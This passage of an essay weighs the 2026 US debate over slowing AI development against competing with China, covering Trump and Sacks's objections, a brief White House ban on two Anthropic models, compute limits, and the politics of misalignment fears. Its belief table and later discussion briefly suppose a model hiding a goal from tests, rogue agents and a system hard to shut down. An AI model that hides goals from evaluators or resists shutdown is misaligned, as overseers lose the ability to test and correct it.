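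House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that there could be no moratorium without losing the edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Trump gave several different answers. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted three rebuffs in as many days. Apart from the argument about China, he and Sacks made these points:

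- The danger is not real. In a live telephone call to Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, Trump called the companies' warnings "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world.
- The government has enough power already. Trump wrote that it has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.
- The companies are acting out of self-interest. Sacks suspected them of wanting rules that would hobble newer rivals, and pointed out that they could face huge liability claims after a damaging cyberattack.
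- Nobody is stopping them. Sacks said he would support any company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening.

The last point leaves out Amodei's main reason for wanting a joint slowdown, which is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Sacks may be right to suspect the motives behind the warnings, but that would not make them false.

The claim about existing powers has some support. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could bypass their safeguards against cyberattacks. It had to use export control law because the United States has no safety law specific to AI. The ban also shows that the administration will hold back a leading American model, despite competition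 from China, when it believes the danger is real. In September, however, Trump did not believe that loss of control was a real danger.

Whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down alone depends on what its companies slow down. ChinaTalk compares limits on computing power or automated research with a rule that companies must hold finished models back for longer. If copying American models saves Chinese developers six months, holding each model back for an extra six months would also delay the copying by about six months, so the gap might hardly change. However, this rule would not slow development inside the companies, where a misaligned system could already be running.

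Limits on computing power would slow American AI development, but would also shrink the lead over China. If computing power quadruples every year, halving what American companies may use sets them back six months. By Sacks's lowest estimate, that is the entire lead, though Chinese developers would also have less to copy.

### A mutual slowdown

Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Trump still refuses to slow down and opposes global regulation of AI. But CNA reported that in the week of the November summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together.

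Less hostile critics of the safety movement set conditions for cooperation. The commenter who objected to the cost of location checks was open to cooperating but "absolutely opposed" to a unilateral pause, and wanted Alexander to renounce one. He was most wary of deals in which the United States limits itself now and China promises to follow later. PauseAI's proposal would meet his condition if China signed it and it was enforced. Even if the two sides agreed on the text of a treaty, they could still disagree about whether China would comply.

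### The beliefs behind the disagreement

Most of these differences come from beliefs about how likely misalignment is, how soon AI could give one country a decisive advantage, and whether Beijing would keep an agreement. The findings in the table should change minds, though some people would resist them.

| Belief | What should make a hawk more willing to slow down | What should make a safety advocate more willing to go fast |
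|---|---|---|
| How likely misalignment is | A model keeps a goal that its developers tried to remove, and hides it in tests | Outsiders secretly train bad goals into models, and developers reliably find and remove them, generation after generation |
| How soon a decisive advantage could come | AI does most AI research, but rivals still keep up | AI does most AI research, but engineers still have time to correct each system |
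| Whether Beijing would keep an agreement | China admits inspectors, and their count of its chips matches outside estimates | Inspectors find a secret training site, or China turns them away after promising access |

The incidents of 2026 changed Amodei's policy on misalignment but not Trump's. Someone who thinks misalignment risk is a hoax can treat a rogue agent as an ordinary software fault, and would probably need to see a system that its makers struggled to shut down to change their mind. Safety advocates have similar trouble interpreting good results, because success with today's models may not carry over to a superintelligence.

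Hawks and safety advocates don't divide neatly over how fast they expect AI to progress. Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky both expect rapid progress, but Aschenbrenner wants to race and Yudkowsky wants to stop. American Global Strategies calls the contest "a marathon, not a sprint", which should make a delay of a few months more acceptable, yet the firm opposes anything that slows American companies. Evidence that AI was rapidly speeding up its own development would probably widen the disagreement, because it would make hawks keener to win and safety advocates keener to stop.

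There is little direct evidence on whether Beijing would keep an AI agreement, because it has never signed one that set limits. American officials complained before the November summit that China had not fully honoured its promises to buy farm goods, though an economist told CNA that it had been buying more. Trade promises are weak evidence of how a state would behave if it thought its survival was at stake. The new incident channel is a better test, though a small one, because China would have to report embarrassing accidents. The United States would have to do the same to earn China's trust.

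### Why the two fears seldom go together

*The fact that an AI arms race would be extremely bad*, an online essay by someone who fears both authoritarian dominance and misaligned AI, says that people who oppose an AI race tend to play down the threat from authoritarian states, while people who see that threat clearly tend to assume that alignment will be fairly easy. The essay calls this a mistake because a foreign government's hostility does not affect how dangerous it is to rush AI.

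Common Dreams' 2026 opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues that the "China threat" seems to be nothing more than a "performative manipulation" used to justify unpopular AI projects, though its author is at least as concerned with jobs and data centres as with loss of control. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* argued more narrowly in 2024 that a congressional commission had called for a race on "threadbare evidence". In 2026, Trump combined his warnings about China with the claim that fears of AI are a hoax.

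These are examples, and nobody seems to have measured how strong the pattern is. It may be weak among the American public, since older people tend to care more than younger people both about leading in AI and about its dangers. The difference between Republicans and Democrats does fit the pattern, however.

Anyone arguing for a policy is tempted to play down the competing danger, since admitting it weakens their case. Distrust adds to this tendency, because companies have cited China so often to argue against regulation that critics may dismiss the threat along with the lobbying. Hawks, in turn, may suspect that warnings about misalignment serve Anthropic's interests.

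A dictator can use AI to dominate the world only if it obeys him, so someone who thinks misalignment is nearly certain can reasonably worry less about this outcome. But that is no reason to think better of the Chinese government, and many safety advocates do not think misalignment is nearly certain.

### People who hold both fears

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Alexander hold both fears. Alexander writes that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China" because they understand what a dictator could do with superintelligence. The essay on the two fears shares these concerns but argues for a different policy. Its author would rather democracies controlled superintelligence if somebody must, but opposes racing on current evidence and wants to keep trying to cooperate, even if the prospects look poor. The author accepts that some circumstances would leave no choice but to race, but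 does not think they have arrived.

One reader of Alexander's article would rather the United States controlled AGI than the Chinese Communist Party, and would rather the Party controlled it than nobody. Many people in both camps could probably accept that ranking and still disagree about how much risk of nobody controlling AGI to accept for a better chance of American control. That is why Aschenbrenner can favour speed and Amodei a slowdown.

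Measures that preserve America's lead over China without speeding up AI development best suit people who fear both misalignment and authoritarian dominance, so Amodei and Alexander both favour strict chip controls. These controls may be the easiest policy for both camps in Washington to accept, but they make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes see no real conflict between Amodei's call to slow down and Washington's refusal, because they think both are meant to contain China.
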